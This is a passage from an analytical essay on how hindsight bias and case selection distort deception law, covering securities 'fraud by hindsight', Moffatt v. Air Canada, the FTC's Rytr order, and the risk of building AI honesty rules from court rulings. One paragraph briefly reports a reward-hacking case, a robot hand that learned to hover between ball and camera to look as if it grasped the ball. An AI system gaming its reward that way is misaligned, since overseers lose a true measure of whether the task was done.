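The FTC's test gives less weight to the outcome, but a decision-maker may still know it. In the bank's case, all 1,000 customers might have concluded that the fee rule had no exceptions, although only two lost money. The 1983 statement treats a material practice as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, so the false beliefs count even without losses. The bank would have to argue that the exception was immaterial because it was so unlikely to apply that it wouldn't have affected anyone's decision. An official who has read the two customers' complaints may find this argument harder to accept, though nobody seems to have tested whether that happens.

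One can estimate the number of false beliefs without looking at losses. For some implied claims, the FTC requires outside evidence that reasonable consumers understand the words in the alleged way. A survey can supply this evidence if respondents read only the advertisement. In other situations, the agency may presume that an omission will give consumers false beliefs, which leaves more to the judgment of people who may already know what happened.

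### "Fraud by hindsight"

Judges in securities cases have called this problem "fraud by hindsight" since 1978, when Judge Henry Friendly used the phrase in *Denny v. Barber*. A bank had published optimistic reports in 1973 and early 1974, then disclosed serious problems with its loans and investments in late 1974. The plaintiffs alleged that it should have disclosed the problems earlier. Friendly upheld the dismissal of the suit, writing that the complaint took facts from later reports and said that they belonged in earlier ones. The complaint did not identify any transactions that the defendants knew were unsound, or were reckless in not recognising as unsound, when they issued the reports.

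Friendly also pointed out that oil prices had soared and New York City had fallen into financial crisis in the meantime. Gulati and colleagues doubt that these facts would have produced much hindsight bias. The bias arises partly because people treat an outcome as evidence about the earlier situation, and an oil shock is little evidence about one bank's lending. In an experiment they cite, people who learned that a freak snowstorm had decided a war did not overestimate how well they could have predicted the result.

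The phrase "fraud by hindsight" became popular after Judge Easterbrook wrote in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990) that "There is no 'fraud by hindsight'". Shareholders of a bank had sued its accountants over bad loans. Easterbrook wrote that plaintiffs could not rely on the contrast between an earlier cheerful report and a later gloomy one alone, since only a fraction of financial declines are due to fraud. They had to give details that pointed to fraud at the time of the earlier report. Courts used the phrase about twice a year before *DiLeo* and about 27 times a year from 1992 to 2002, while the number of securities class actions rose only about threefold.

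A failure is some evidence of fraud, just as harm is some evidence of carelessness, though Easterbrook was right that most failures are not frauds. Suppose 100 of 1,000 optimistic forecasts are fraudulent, and 80% of the fraudulent forecasts fail, compared with 20% of the honest ones. Then 80 fraudulent forecasts and 180 honest ones will fail. A failed forecast therefore has a 31% chance of being fraudulent, up from 10% before anyone knew the result.

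Gulati and colleagues make this argument without the figures. They add that a failure is most informative at the *pleading stage*, when a judge has only the complaint and must decide whether the suit continues. Once the parties have exchanged documents and testimony, the judge knows much of what the managers knew and learns less from the failure. The less time there is between the statement and the bad news, the more likely it is that the company already knew the news when it made the statement. If a company announces that its chief executive is resigning after a dispute with the board, it almost certainly knew about the dispute five minutes earlier, and it probably knew a week earlier.

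### Correcting a bias or clearing the docket

Gulati and colleagues asked why judges use the phrase "fraud by hindsight." Judges might be trying to correct hindsight bias, or they might have found a respectable reason to dismiss suits they consider weak. If they wanted to correct the bias, they would invoke the phrase mostly late in a suit, when the outcome adds little to the other evidence, and would often apply it to materiality. They would also compare the defendant's conduct with standards set in advance, such as accounting rules, and protect plaintiffs from hindsight as well as defendants. If they wanted to reduce their caseloads, they would use the phrase early and concentrate on scienter, the required state of mind, because a complaint fails without it even if it alleges many material omissions.

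To test the predictions, they searched a legal database for federal opinions in securities class actions. Between 1991 and 2002, 320 of 1,097 opinions (29%) contained the phrase. Defendants won in 70% of these and in 47% of the others. Of the 320 opinions, 299 came at the pleading stage and 21 at summary judgment, a later stage at which the judge can consider evidence. Most published securities opinions concern pleadings anyway, so the researchers also compared opinions with and without the phrase from 1997 to 2002. Summary judgments made up 3% of those with it and 12% of those without it. More than 98% of the uses concerned scienter.

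They then read 125 of the opinions to see whether the doctrine had stopped judges from relying on the outcome. In 100, the judge seemed to have fully considered the outcome, usually before deciding that it did not adequately support the allegation of fraud. In 21 more, the reference to hindsight had no apparent connection to the outcome. Only four judges rejected the outcome as unreliable evidence.

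Gulati and colleagues conclude, partly from a comparison between regions, that "fraud by hindsight" was mainly a catchphrase for complaints with too few facts, and that judges used it to manage cases. Before 1995, some federal appeals courts demanded unusually detailed allegations of scienter, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, refused. Congress imposed a strict standard nationwide that year. The Ninth Circuit received about a third of securities class actions, but it accounted for only 5 of the 83 opinions that used the phrase from 1991 to 1994 (6%). From 1996 to 2002, it accounted for 34 of 211 (16%).

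This explanation is persuasive, but some of the figures are weaker than they look. The gap in win rates does not show that the phrase helped defendants, because judges may have added it after deciding to dismiss. The 98% figure depends on how the researchers read the opinions. When they classified uses by the section of the opinion where the phrase appeared, about 60% concerned scienter and 35% materiality. They also relied on published opinions, which may differ from unpublished ones. The better evidence against the bias-correction theory is that judges mostly warned against the bias and then trusted their own reading of the facts, although experiments give little reason to think that a warning works.

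Hindsight changes how people interpret evidence from the time of the statement, so demanding such evidence, as many judges do, doesn't help much. After a product fails, an engineer's worried memo can look like the warning that everyone ignored, even if it was one of dozens of mixed reports at the time.

### Mistakes in both directions

A judge who takes the slogan against "fraud by hindsight" too literally can dismiss a good claim. In *Zucker v. Quasha* (1995), the mail-order company Hanover Direct sold securities to the public when 95% of the quarter had passed, without disclosing how the quarter was going. Soon afterwards it reported disappointing figures. The plaintiffs asked the court to infer that the company had known about the trend. The court refused, after stating that fraud by hindsight was not a valid claim. Gulati and colleagues think the timing alone justified letting the plaintiffs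 seek more evidence. They found only a handful of such cases among those they read, and accept that the judges may have thought the evidence was weak anyway.

Hindsight can also help defendants by making their warnings look clearer. Under the *bespeaks caution* doctrine, a court may find that an optimistic statement was immaterial because the company had also warned about the risk. Gulati and colleagues imagine a company that predicts ten years of growth under its chief executive, while its prospectus includes a warning that the company depends on her health and cannot guarantee it. She has a heart attack, the share price collapses and investors sue. The health warning was one of many, and most readers would reasonably have passed over it, but after the heart attack it looks like a plain statement of what was coming, and the investors' trust in the forecast looks careless.

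Courts use this doctrine readily, sometimes in the same opinion that condemns fraud by hindsight. Deception rulings may therefore be mistaken by being too harsh or too lenient. Someone who assumed they were all too harsh and relaxed every rule drawn from them would compound the errors in the mistaken dismissals. A dismissal at the pleading stage is also poor evidence that a statement was honest, because it often means only that the plaintiff could not describe the fraud in enough detail before seeing the company's documents.

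### Inferring what a speaker knew

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires plaintiffs to allege facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter. It also generally keeps them from obtaining the defendant's documents while a motion to dismiss is pending. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court explained that an inference of fraud is strong only if a reasonable person would find it cogent and at least as compelling as any innocent explanation.

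Courts do not put numbers on this comparison, but the earlier example shows where hindsight could affect it. A 31% chance that the failed forecast was fraudulent is not enough for the claim to survive. Suppose the plaintiffs also have an internal email, written at the time of the forecast, that expresses doubts. A careful reader would think this email 1.5 times as likely to exist if the forecast was fraudulent as if it was honest. The chance of fraud rises to 40%, and the claim still fails. If knowing that the forecast failed leads the judge to think the same email three times as likely under fraud, the chance rises to 57% and the claim survives.

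Judges also disagree about which facts suggest scienter. Donelson and Prentice examined securities claims against external auditors, where plaintiffs cite facts such as the size or number of accounting errors or a later correction of the accounts. They found few facts that courts consistently treated as evidence for or against scienter. In their view, this leaves judges with almost unlimited discretion, which psychological research suggests makes unconscious bias worse. They studied only one kind of defendant, and inconsistent rulings could have many causes besides hindsight. But the inconsistency means a developer would struggle to draw a stable list of signs of dishonest intent from these cases.

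Hindsight may also combine with other errors. Quintanilla's *(Mis)Judging Intent* examines the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to explain conduct by a person's character and underestimate the situation. After a business disaster, judges may too readily assume that greedy executives caused it. Quintanilla recommends that judges compare guilty and innocent explanations at summary judgment too, as *Tellabs* requires at the start of a suit. The advice is sensible, but he acknowledges that researchers still need to test whether it corrects the error enough.

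Bourtin worries in *Fighting Hindsight Bias in White-Collar Investigations* that prosecutors usually have to infer intent from ambiguous records, so honest mistakes look deliberate afterwards. He defends clients in such investigations, so he has an interest in the point, though that does not make it wrong. He also claims that worse outcomes produce a stronger bias. The evidence for this is less clear than he suggests, since the size of the damage made no difference in the railroad experiment.

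### Moffatt v. Air Canada

These issues also arise when the speaker is a machine, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the airline's website, where the policy excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but did not get the reduction. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

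The finding that the answer was misleading did not depend on hindsight, because the chatbot contradicted a policy that Air Canada already had. The loss was properly relevant at the next step, where Moffatt had to prove it.

The finding on care is more debatable, because the tribunal came close to inferring carelessness from the error itself. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, decided that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot's accuracy. But Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Rivers's decision does not discuss how the company built or tested it, how often it made mistakes or what better checks would have cost. The chatbot could have given the same wrong answer even if Air Canada had tested it thoroughly and missed only that error.

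That inference may still have been correct. Air Canada was in the best position to describe its precautions and did not do so. The correct policy was on its own website, so it would not have needed unusual foresight to check the chatbot against it before anyone asked. The tribunal also did not reason from the size or likelihood of Moffatt's loss, which participants in the hindsight experiments had to do. The adjudicator was working with a thin record, and the ruling is not clear evidence of hindsight bias.

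Rivers drew an explicit *adverse inference*, the assumption that a party withheld evidence because the evidence would have hurt its case, but he used it only to settle the price of the reduced fare. The basis for the finding on care would have been easier to see if he had applied the same reasoning to Air Canada's testing.

Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information through the link. Someone who already knows the two answers conflicted can easily think a sensible customer would have clicked it. Rivers rejected the argument because the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another or check one against the other. He also accepted Moffatt's statement that a last-minute flight at full fare would have been out of the question. People can misremember such intentions once they know the cost, but Moffatt's conduct supported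 the statement, since Moffatt called about the discounted fare on the day of the first booking and applied six days later.

The decision also records that in February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. American courts often keep evidence of later repairs from juries, who may treat a repair as an admission of fault. The Canadian tribunal may accept evidence that a court would exclude. Rivers included the representative's admission in his account of the facts but did not rely on it in his reasons on care. Someone summarising the case for a dataset could easily omit that distinction.

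Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. But the decision contains two different standards. Rivers wrote that a company must take reasonable care to make its statements accurate. In response to Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, he also wrote that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website. A reader who remembers only the second statement would conclude that care is irrelevant.

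### Rytr and the absence of harm

The FTC's case against Rytr raised the opposite difficulty, because the agency acted without proof that anyone had suffered harm. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant, which had a feature for generating testimonials and reviews. In September 2024 the agency included the company in Operation AI Comply, a group of five enforcement actions. It alleged that Rytr had given users the means to deceive people with false reviews, and that offering the service was also unfair. Rytr settled by agreeing to an order that barred it from selling such a service, so no court tested the allegations.

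The FTC set aside its final order against Rytr on 22 December 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the agency found that the alleged facts did not violate the law, that the order did not benefit consumers, and that it therefore burdened AI innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the agency's objection to condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

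There are good reasons to require more than possible misuse. Almost any writing tool can produce a false review, and people can imagine harms as easily as they can exaggerate how foreseeable real ones were. But if regulators act only after consumers have lost money, every case they decide will involve a bad outcome, and they will have to assess the defendant's conduct in hindsight.

Lawyers have read the reversal both ways. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) describes it as rejecting theories that depend mainly on speculative misuse by others. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) goes further and predicts that the agency will require evidence of consumer harm before it uses its power over unfair practices. That policy would demand more than the statute does, since the statute also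 covers practices that are *likely* to cause substantial injury. It would not change the 1983 test for deception, under which the agency can act against a misleading claim before anyone loses money. The agency said in its announcement, quoted in Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*, that it would continue to pursue those who deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

Politics also makes the reversal hard to treat as a considered change in the law of deception. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025), only two of the agency's five seats were filled, both by Republicans, who reviewed the order under the president's plan. Rytr agreed to both the original order and its reversal, so nobody argued the other side before a judge. A developer who had labelled the 2024 complaint an example of unlawful conduct would have had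 to change the label in 2025, although Rytr's conduct in 2024 had not changed.

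## Which deceptive acts become decided cases

Jake Moffatt pursued Air Canada over a chatbot's wrong answer until a tribunal published a ruling. Most misleading answers never lead to a ruling. Many of the people who receive them lose nothing, and some lose money without finding out why. Others complain and get a refund, settle, or can't find a lawyer who wants the case. Decided cases are therefore not a random sample of deceptive acts.

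### From a loss to a published ruling

The victim of a deception may not notice it, unlike the victims of most accidents. A driver in a collision knows it happened, but a customer who pays an unexpected $500 fee may assume that the bank explained it somewhere and she missed it. Court records can therefore contain only deceptions that someone discovered.

Researchers have measured some of the later stages, mostly in other fields. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip*, a comparison of published and unpublished employment discrimination cases, cites research finding that people who said they had experienced discrimination at work were less likely to complain, see a lawyer or sue than people in almost any other type of dispute.

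Most of the claims that do reach a lawyer settle and so never become decided cases. New York requires lawyers who work for a share of the client's winnings to report how each case ended. Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017), in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, used these reports for 2004 to 2013 and found that 84% of cases in the state courts settled. Judges ended very few by ruling on legal motions before trial. In securities class actions, by contrast, most of the published opinions that Gulati and colleagues studied came at the pleading stage.

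Appeals narrow the record further. Schauer reports in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), a law article discussed below, that the US Supreme Court issued full opinions in 83 of 7,781 cases in the term that began in October 2003, and that federal appeals courts commonly decide cases without any opinion. Agency cases can also end without a judge's ruling on disputed facts. When the FTC settles by consent order, as it did with Rytr, the public gets the agency's allegations and the company's promises.

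These figures come from different courts and different kinds of claim, and none measures deception. Multiplying them would not give the share of deceptive statements that end in a ruling, so the following example uses invented rates.

### One ruling from 100,000 answers

Suppose the bank's assistant gives its short answer to 100,000 customers. At the rate of 2 in 1,000, 200 of them lose $500 each. Ten complain, and one of the ten cases ends in a published ruling. Readers of the ruling learn of one $500 loss that an extra sentence costing $2 would have prevented. Every case in the file involves harm, although the short answer harms 0.2% of the customers who receive it.

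A careful reader might try to work back from the file to the true rate. Write *N* for the number of answers, *h* for the probability that an answer causes a loss, and *r* for the probability that a loss leads to a ruling. The expected number of rulings is

*N* × *h* × *r* = 100,000 × 0.002 × 0.005 = 1.

The expected number of rulings is also 1 with 1,000 answers, a 20% chance of loss and the same *r*, or with 100,000 answers, a 2% chance of loss and one ruling for every 2,000 losses. The expected loss per customer is $1 in the bank's case but $100 and $10 in these two, where the omission would be indefensible. Someone who has only the ruling can't tell these situations apart. Ten rulings would be just as ambiguous, because the reader would still not know *N* or *r*.

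The share of harmful cases in the file is no more informative. If people sue only after losing money, that share is 100% whatever the value of *h*. If an agency sometimes acts before anyone loses money, the file might contain 80 cases with a loss and 20 without, so the odds of harm in the file would be 4 to 1. Those odds equal the odds of harm among all answers multiplied by how many times more likely a harmful answer is to reach the file than a harmless one. If a harmful answer is 2,000 times more likely to get there, about 0.2% of all answers cause a loss. If it is 200 times more likely, about 2% do. The bank's omission would be reasonable at the lower rate and careless at the higher one, but the file would have the same 80/20 split at both rates.

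A single ruling is still enough to show that particular wording can mislead someone and what harm may result. To learn how often this happens, a developer needs information about the customers who never complained.

### Priest and Klein's model of trial

The best-known theory of which disputes reach trial comes from George Priest and Benjamin Klein's 1984 article *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), explain the model and review how well it has held up.

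Priest and Klein place every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's behaviour departed from the legal standard, which is itself a point on the line. The plaintiff wins if the dispute falls on one side of that point and loses if it falls on the other. Both parties know where the standard is, but each estimates the position of their dispute with a random error and uses that estimate to work out how likely the plaintiff is to win.

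Let *P*ₚ be the plaintiff's estimate of that probability and *P*𝑑 the defendant's. Let *J* be the damages, *C* the two sides' combined cost of a trial and *S* their combined cost of settling. The plaintiff will not settle for less than a trial is worth to her, and the defendant will not pay more than he expects a trial to cost him. No sum satisfies both, and the case goes to trial, if

*P*ₚ − *P*𝑑 > (*C* − *S*) / *J*.

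For example, if the damages are $10,000 and a trial costs $2,500 more than a settlement, the parties go to trial only if their estimates differ by more than 25 percentage points. Klerman and Lee show why a trial is more likely in a close case. A plaintiff who places the dispute exactly on the legal standard puts her chance of winning at 50%. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation more favourable to him puts her chance at 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. If both estimates shift two standard deviations in the defendant's favour, their estimates of her chance become 2.2% and 0.1%. The parties disagree about the facts as much as before, but the gap is now 2 points, so they settle.

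Trials should therefore cluster near the legal standard. If they cluster tightly enough, about half will fall on each side of it, and plaintiffs will win about half of them wherever the standard is. The win rate approaches 50% as the parties' errors approach zero, but the number of trials also approaches zero.

The model also assumes that neither side minds risk, that the plaintiff stands to win what the defendant stands to lose, and that the parties settle whenever there is a sum both would accept. Klerman and Lee doubt the last assumption most. In newer models, one side can know more than the other, which fits deception well because the speaker usually knows better than the plaintiff what the speaker knew. Most of these models still predict that tried cases will differ from settled ones, but they do not support the 50% figure.

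The bank and its customer are also unlikely to have equal stakes, because a ruling for one customer could encourage the other 199 to sue. The bank would have good reason to settle strong claims and fight weak ones. Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would win less than half of trials when the defendant has more at stake, and Klerman and Lee report that tests have partially confirmed this. Rulings about large companies may therefore make their conduct look better than it is.

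The formula also shows why small consumer deceptions rarely get a ruling. For a $500 claim, if a trial costs the two sides together $500 more than settling, the right-hand side equals 1 and no disagreement about the odds can justify a trial. To get a ruling, claims this small need a cheap forum, such as the tribunal that heard Moffatt's case, or enough customers to combine their claims.

If trials do cluster near the legal standard, hindsight bias can change more of their verdicts, because Wittlin found that knowing the outcome changes far more verdicts in close cases than in easy ones. Win rates might not reveal the bias. Suppose hindsight lowers the risk at which courts condemn an omission from 0.4% to 0.2%. Experienced lawyers predict what courts will do, so they would settle the disputes that were clear by the 0.2% standard and try the ones near it. In Priest and Klein's limiting case,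 plaintiffs would win half of those trials, just as they would before unbiased courts.

### What later research found

Most of the evidence supports the basic claim that trials are not a random sample of disputes. *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* reports strong support for Priest and Klein's theory in how trial rates and plaintiffs' win rates vary together across judges and types of case. Klerman and Lee conclude that a large body of research confirms the basic claim but offers only modest support for the 50% prediction.

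By contrast, Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, found that settlements and court awards in New York records had very similar distributions and nearly the same average. One interpretation, they wrote, is that selection effects are small or absent. Every existing model predicted some selection, so they built a new one to fit this possibility. But similar payments do not prove similar conduct, since a bank might pay $500 to settle a claim about a lie or about an honest mistake.

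Researchers also disagree about what can be inferred from plaintiffs' win rates. Priest and Klein thought selection was too strong for anyone to infer the legal standard from them. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, replied that selection is only partial, so a change in the law may still show up in the share of trials that plaintiffs win. Gelbach (2016) considers their support for this use of win rates "unduly optimistic" because selection effects make it harder to measure changes in legal rules.

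This dispute has limited importance for someone writing rules about honesty. Even if Klerman and Lee are right, we can use win rates to learn something about the law but not to estimate how often the bank's answer causes a loss. The New York comparison has the same limit because it covers only people who had already hired a lawyer. Neither kind of data includes the 99,800 customers who lost nothing.

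### Close cases and flagrant cases

Priest and Klein's model covers disputes that already exist, but the incentives to start a dispute favour a different kind of case. A lawyer who takes a third of the winnings would earn about $167 from the bank's customer, and would much prefer a client with a large loss and clear proof. An agency with limited staff has reason to pursue practices that hurt many people or that nobody could defend. If these incentives dominate, the record will contain more fake cancer cures and empty investment funds than omitted fee exceptions. This seems plausible given the incentives, but testing it would require data on the cases that lawyers and agencies turned down.

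Agencies may also misjudge which cases deserve attention. *Behavioral Economics and the SEC* (Choi and Pritchard, 2003) argues that officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US securities regulator, may suffer from overconfidence, groupthink and other biases. The agency faces little competitive pressure to correct these biases because it is the only regulator in its field. The paper is about when the agency should intervene in markets, but its argument also gives some reason to doubt that the agency's choice of cases reflects how common or harmful each practice is.

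The two expectations are compatible because they apply at different stages. Lawyers and agencies may start with flagrant cases, and defendants with no good answer may then settle, which leaves the closer disputes for trial. The skew would then depend on where a developer gets the cases:

| Source of cases | Likely to be over-represented | Likely to be scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and appeal rulings | Close disputes with enough money at stake to justify the cost | Obvious lies, plainly honest statements and small losses |
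| Pleading-stage rulings in securities cases | Optimistic statements that preceded a large fall in price | Frauds that nobody noticed and forecasts that came true |
| Agency complaints and consent orders | Flagrant or widespread practices, and practices that suit the agency's current priorities | Borderline conduct and the defendant's side of the story |
| Small-claims rulings | Modest losses, persistent claimants and thin records | Complicated frauds and victims who gave up |

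These are inferences from the models and incentives, and the entry on agency cases is the least certain. The Rytr case, which had no proven losses, did not fit that entry well. A developer who combined all four sources would have more variety but still could not learn from them how common any kind of deception is.

### Schauer's objection to making rules from cases

A judge who announces a rule while deciding a case faces much the same sampling problem as a developer who later reads the ruling. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, praised the common law for deciding the case first and determining the principle afterwards. Lawyers have generally agreed that a real dispute helps a judge see what a rule would do in practice. Schauer argues that the dispute may instead make the rule worse.

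A judge who makes a rule has to estimate what the many future acts it covers will be like, but she has only one case in front of her. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind, so Schauer expects her to treat that case as more typical than it is. Because she also has to decide the case, she may choose whichever rule most directly gives these parties the right result.

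One of Schauer's examples, *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), concerns false statements. An Alabama official had won a libel verdict that threatened the civil rights movement and its supporters. The Supreme Court ruled that public officials must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Schauer thinks the same justices would almost certainly have written a different rule if someone had simply asked them for one on libel and public figures. Forty years later, no other country had adopted the actual malice rule. If he is right, the facts of the case led the Court to a more lenient rule, so rules drawn from unusual cases are not always too harsh.

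In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court had to decide which expert witnesses a jury may hear. The expert blamed a tyre's design for its failure, although the tyre had worn bald and had been badly repaired several times. Schauer says the Court wrote a rule for bogus experts without any serious data on how many experts are bogus. He admits that his examples may be unrepresentative, but thinks they support the view that the distortion is both possible and frequent. A few chosen cases are much better evidence that it is possible than that it is frequent. He also suspects a real case distorts a rule more than an imagined one does, but he leaves others to test that.

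Schauer doubts that courts revise the right rules. A rule that gives the right result 99% of the time may be very good, but judges will think it much worse than it is if people litigate only the other 1%. The bank's short answer works for 99.8% of customers, and a court will hear only from the rest. A mistaken rule, on the other hand, may survive because it makes the result of later disputes clear, which gives the parties little reason to go to trial and judges few chances to correct it.

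Suppose the ruling against the bank leads it to recite every exception. Customers as a whole are then worse off, but none of them will sue over a $2 loss. Schauer notes that companies that are often in court have an incentive to challenge rules that hurt them, but here the customers bear most of the loss, so the bank may prefer to comply.

Schauer suggests that courts decide early cases narrowly and announce a broad rule only after they have seen many examples. He also thinks his argument favours leaving more rule-making to bodies that can study a whole class of conduct, though he does not claim that legislation is better overall.

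### Whether many cases correct one another

Rachlinski, one of the researchers behind the Duluth flood experiment, accepts much of this criticism in a reply to Schauer, *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006). He writes that courts usually act after a harm, so they always have an injured or aggrieved party before them. Legislatures make rules for the future and are more used to weighing one group's gain against another's loss.

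Rachlinski cites an experiment by Holyoak and Simon in which participants decided whether a defendant was liable for posting allegedly defamatory material on an internet bulletin board. They had to judge whether a bulletin board is like a newspaper, which would give the defendant more protection. Information about the defendant's character affected both the verdict and whether participants accepted the analogy. Sympathy for one defendant can therefore change the legal reasoning that other people will later rely on.

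Judging one case at a time can also distort how serious a deception seems. In a study by Cass Sunstein and colleagues, people who saw only an egregious fraud awarded higher punitive damages than people who saw only a serious injury from a dangerous product. Participants who judged the two together gave the higher award for the injury. Rachlinski explains that those who saw only the fraud had compared it with other frauds, and by that standard it was outrageous. A collection of only deception cases encourages the same comparison.

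But legislatures can also generalize too far from one example. In the late 1970s chemical waste leaked into homes at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built over an old dump. Congress responded with a law that made companies and landowners pay for cleaning up such sites even if they had taken reasonable care. Rachlinski thinks the law suited Love Canal, where one solvent company had dumped the waste and people lived above it. It worked badly at sites with insolvent companies or no residents nearby. He compares this to *overfitting* in statistics, where a model matches its original data so closely that it predicts new data poorly. A developer who writes a rule after one notorious AI failure could make the same mistake, even if the rule isn't based on court cases.

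Rachlinski defends courts on the ground that they try many solutions and can discard the bad ones. Appeal judges review a trial judge's legal rulings without hearing the witnesses, and courts in different states can reach different answers. Courts also see the same problem from different sides. In disputes over low introductory credit card rates, for example, a customer may sue to recover money in one case and a lender may sue to collect it in another. Over time, judges and scholars can pick out the rules that work and simplify them. Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, finds Schauer's warnings persuasive but thinks his overall judgment of the common law may be too severe.

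This answers the worry about unusual cases well. A court that sees both an especially sympathetic customer and an especially careless one is less likely to build its rule around either. It is a weaker answer to the filters, because they affect every case in the same way. Appeal judges and judges in other states still know that the customer lost money. A lender that sues to collect a debt brings a different point of view, but its customer still faces a loss.

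Rachlinski concludes that neither method of making law is better in general. He favours courts for sorting accidents and disasters into categories, and legislatures for long-standing problems that require careful study and a balance of interests. The bank's omission is the second kind of problem, because the right answer depends on weighing a rare $500 loss against a small burden on everyone. More rulings would help a developer see the different ways a short answer can mislead, but not how many customers it served well.

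## How a rule drawn from cases can demand knowledge of the future

A court that rules against the bank knows that the exception applied to the customer who sued, but the assistant won't know whether it applies to the next customer who asks. If a developer turns the ruling into a rule without allowing for this difference, the assistant may have to act on a fact it can't learn until later. The mistake is easy to miss because the rule gives sensible results in every case the developer has read.

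### Where case-based methods find their cases

Several researchers have proposed using cases to guide AI systems, but many of their cases did not come from courts. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, applied the idea of precedent to content moderation. Their cases were Reddit comments that moderators had kept or removed, and social media posts that crowd workers had rated for toxicity. For each new item, their system retrieved 15 past items with similar text. A person or a language model marked the ones similar enough to serve as precedents, and the earlier decisions on those determined the decision on the new item.

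They compared this with decisions based on written guidelines and counted how often each method matched the decision on record. In four of the five groups they studied, decisions based on precedents matched more often, by 16 to 23 percentage points when people decided and by 21 to 33 points when a language model did. The exception was the subreddit r/AmItheAsshole, where neither difference was statistically significant.

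Later harm hardly affects these decisions, since the record is little more than the comment itself. It can affect court rulings, and two features of the method would then cause problems. First, the gains depended on making the precedents binding. In the four groups where precedents helped, people who read them but decided freely did not do significantly better than people with guidelines. The method therefore works by reproducing earlier decisions, and it would also reproduce rulings distorted by hindsight. Second, the method depends on finding a past case with the right decision. Chen and Zhang calculated that even someone who always picked the best available precedent would often fall short of 100% accuracy when the system retrieved only a few cases. Retrieving more rulings won't help if every ruling on short answers condemns them.

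*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) started from 33 legal questions that people might ask an AI system, many of them from the subreddit r/legaladvice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks for a legal strategy. Twenty legal experts discussed which kinds of response would be appropriate and which facts mattered, such as whether any players were children. GPT-4 then wrote variants of each question that changed one of those facts. In the last step, crowd workers rate five types of response, from a refusal to a specific answer, for how appropriate and how harmful they are.

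Raters do not know what happened to the person who asked, and in the variants no real person asked. This protects the ratings from hindsight, but it also means that raters can only guess how often a response does harm.

*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) converted US court opinions on fiduciary duty, the duty of someone such as a financial adviser to act in a client's interest, into thousands of labels for testing language models. The best model tested agreed with 78% of the labels, while a model from 2020 agreed with 27%, worse than guessing. Each example describes a situation and includes a "legal reward" that records the court's view. *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law* (2024) prints some labels of this kind from a case involving M&T Bank. In one situation, the plan "failed to use its bargaining power as a large institutional investor" to get the cheapest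 shares. Whether cheaper shares were available was a fact at the time, so this need not be hindsight bias. But the word "failed" reveals the verdict before the model reaches the label.

Nay notes the effect of hindsight in an engineering example, a robot hand that researchers had rewarded for appearing, on camera, to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera. Nay remarks that the flaw in the reward may look simple to fix afterward, although experienced researchers had not prevented it. Hindsight also makes many defendants' mistakes look obvious in a court opinion.

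Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, would like members of the public to decide cases generated by a language model and explain their reasons. They would see an outcome only if the generated case included one. He also suggests checking judges with a classifier trained on case law to predict whether a court would find liability. Each training case would be labeled with its ruling, and its facts would normally include the harm.

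Caputo also warns that nobody can fully predict how a model will extend a set of cases to a new one, because any two cases are alike and unlike in countless ways. The most noticeable likeness among deception rulings is that almost every condemned statement came before a loss. A model, or a developer reading quickly, could conclude that the rule is to avoid statements that lead to a loss. That rule fits the rulings well, but speakers can't check before they speak whether a statement will lead to a loss.

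### What developers have published

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys proposals to build law into AI systems. It recommends using court opinions, statutes and legal treatises in training data and specifications, partly because courts test rules in real disputes. A developer who used whole opinions this way would usually show the model how the events in each case turned out.

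Leading developers do not seem to have drawn their honesty rules from court opinions. According to Kolt and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec requires its systems to comply with applicable law. Anthropic's first constitution for its Claude models, published in 2023, included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, neither a court ruling. Its 2026 replacement no longer incorporates such legal texts. Kolt and colleagues complain that developers often train for broad stand-ins for good behaviour, such as "helpfulness, honesty, and harmlessness", and that specifications have traditionally contained few worked examples, though they add that recent versions are longer and more detailed.

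A model could still pick up a standard distorted by hindsight even if no developer writes a specification based on cases. Its first stage of training uses large collections of case law, and an instruction to obey the law includes deception law as courts have interpreted it.

### Rules that nobody can follow

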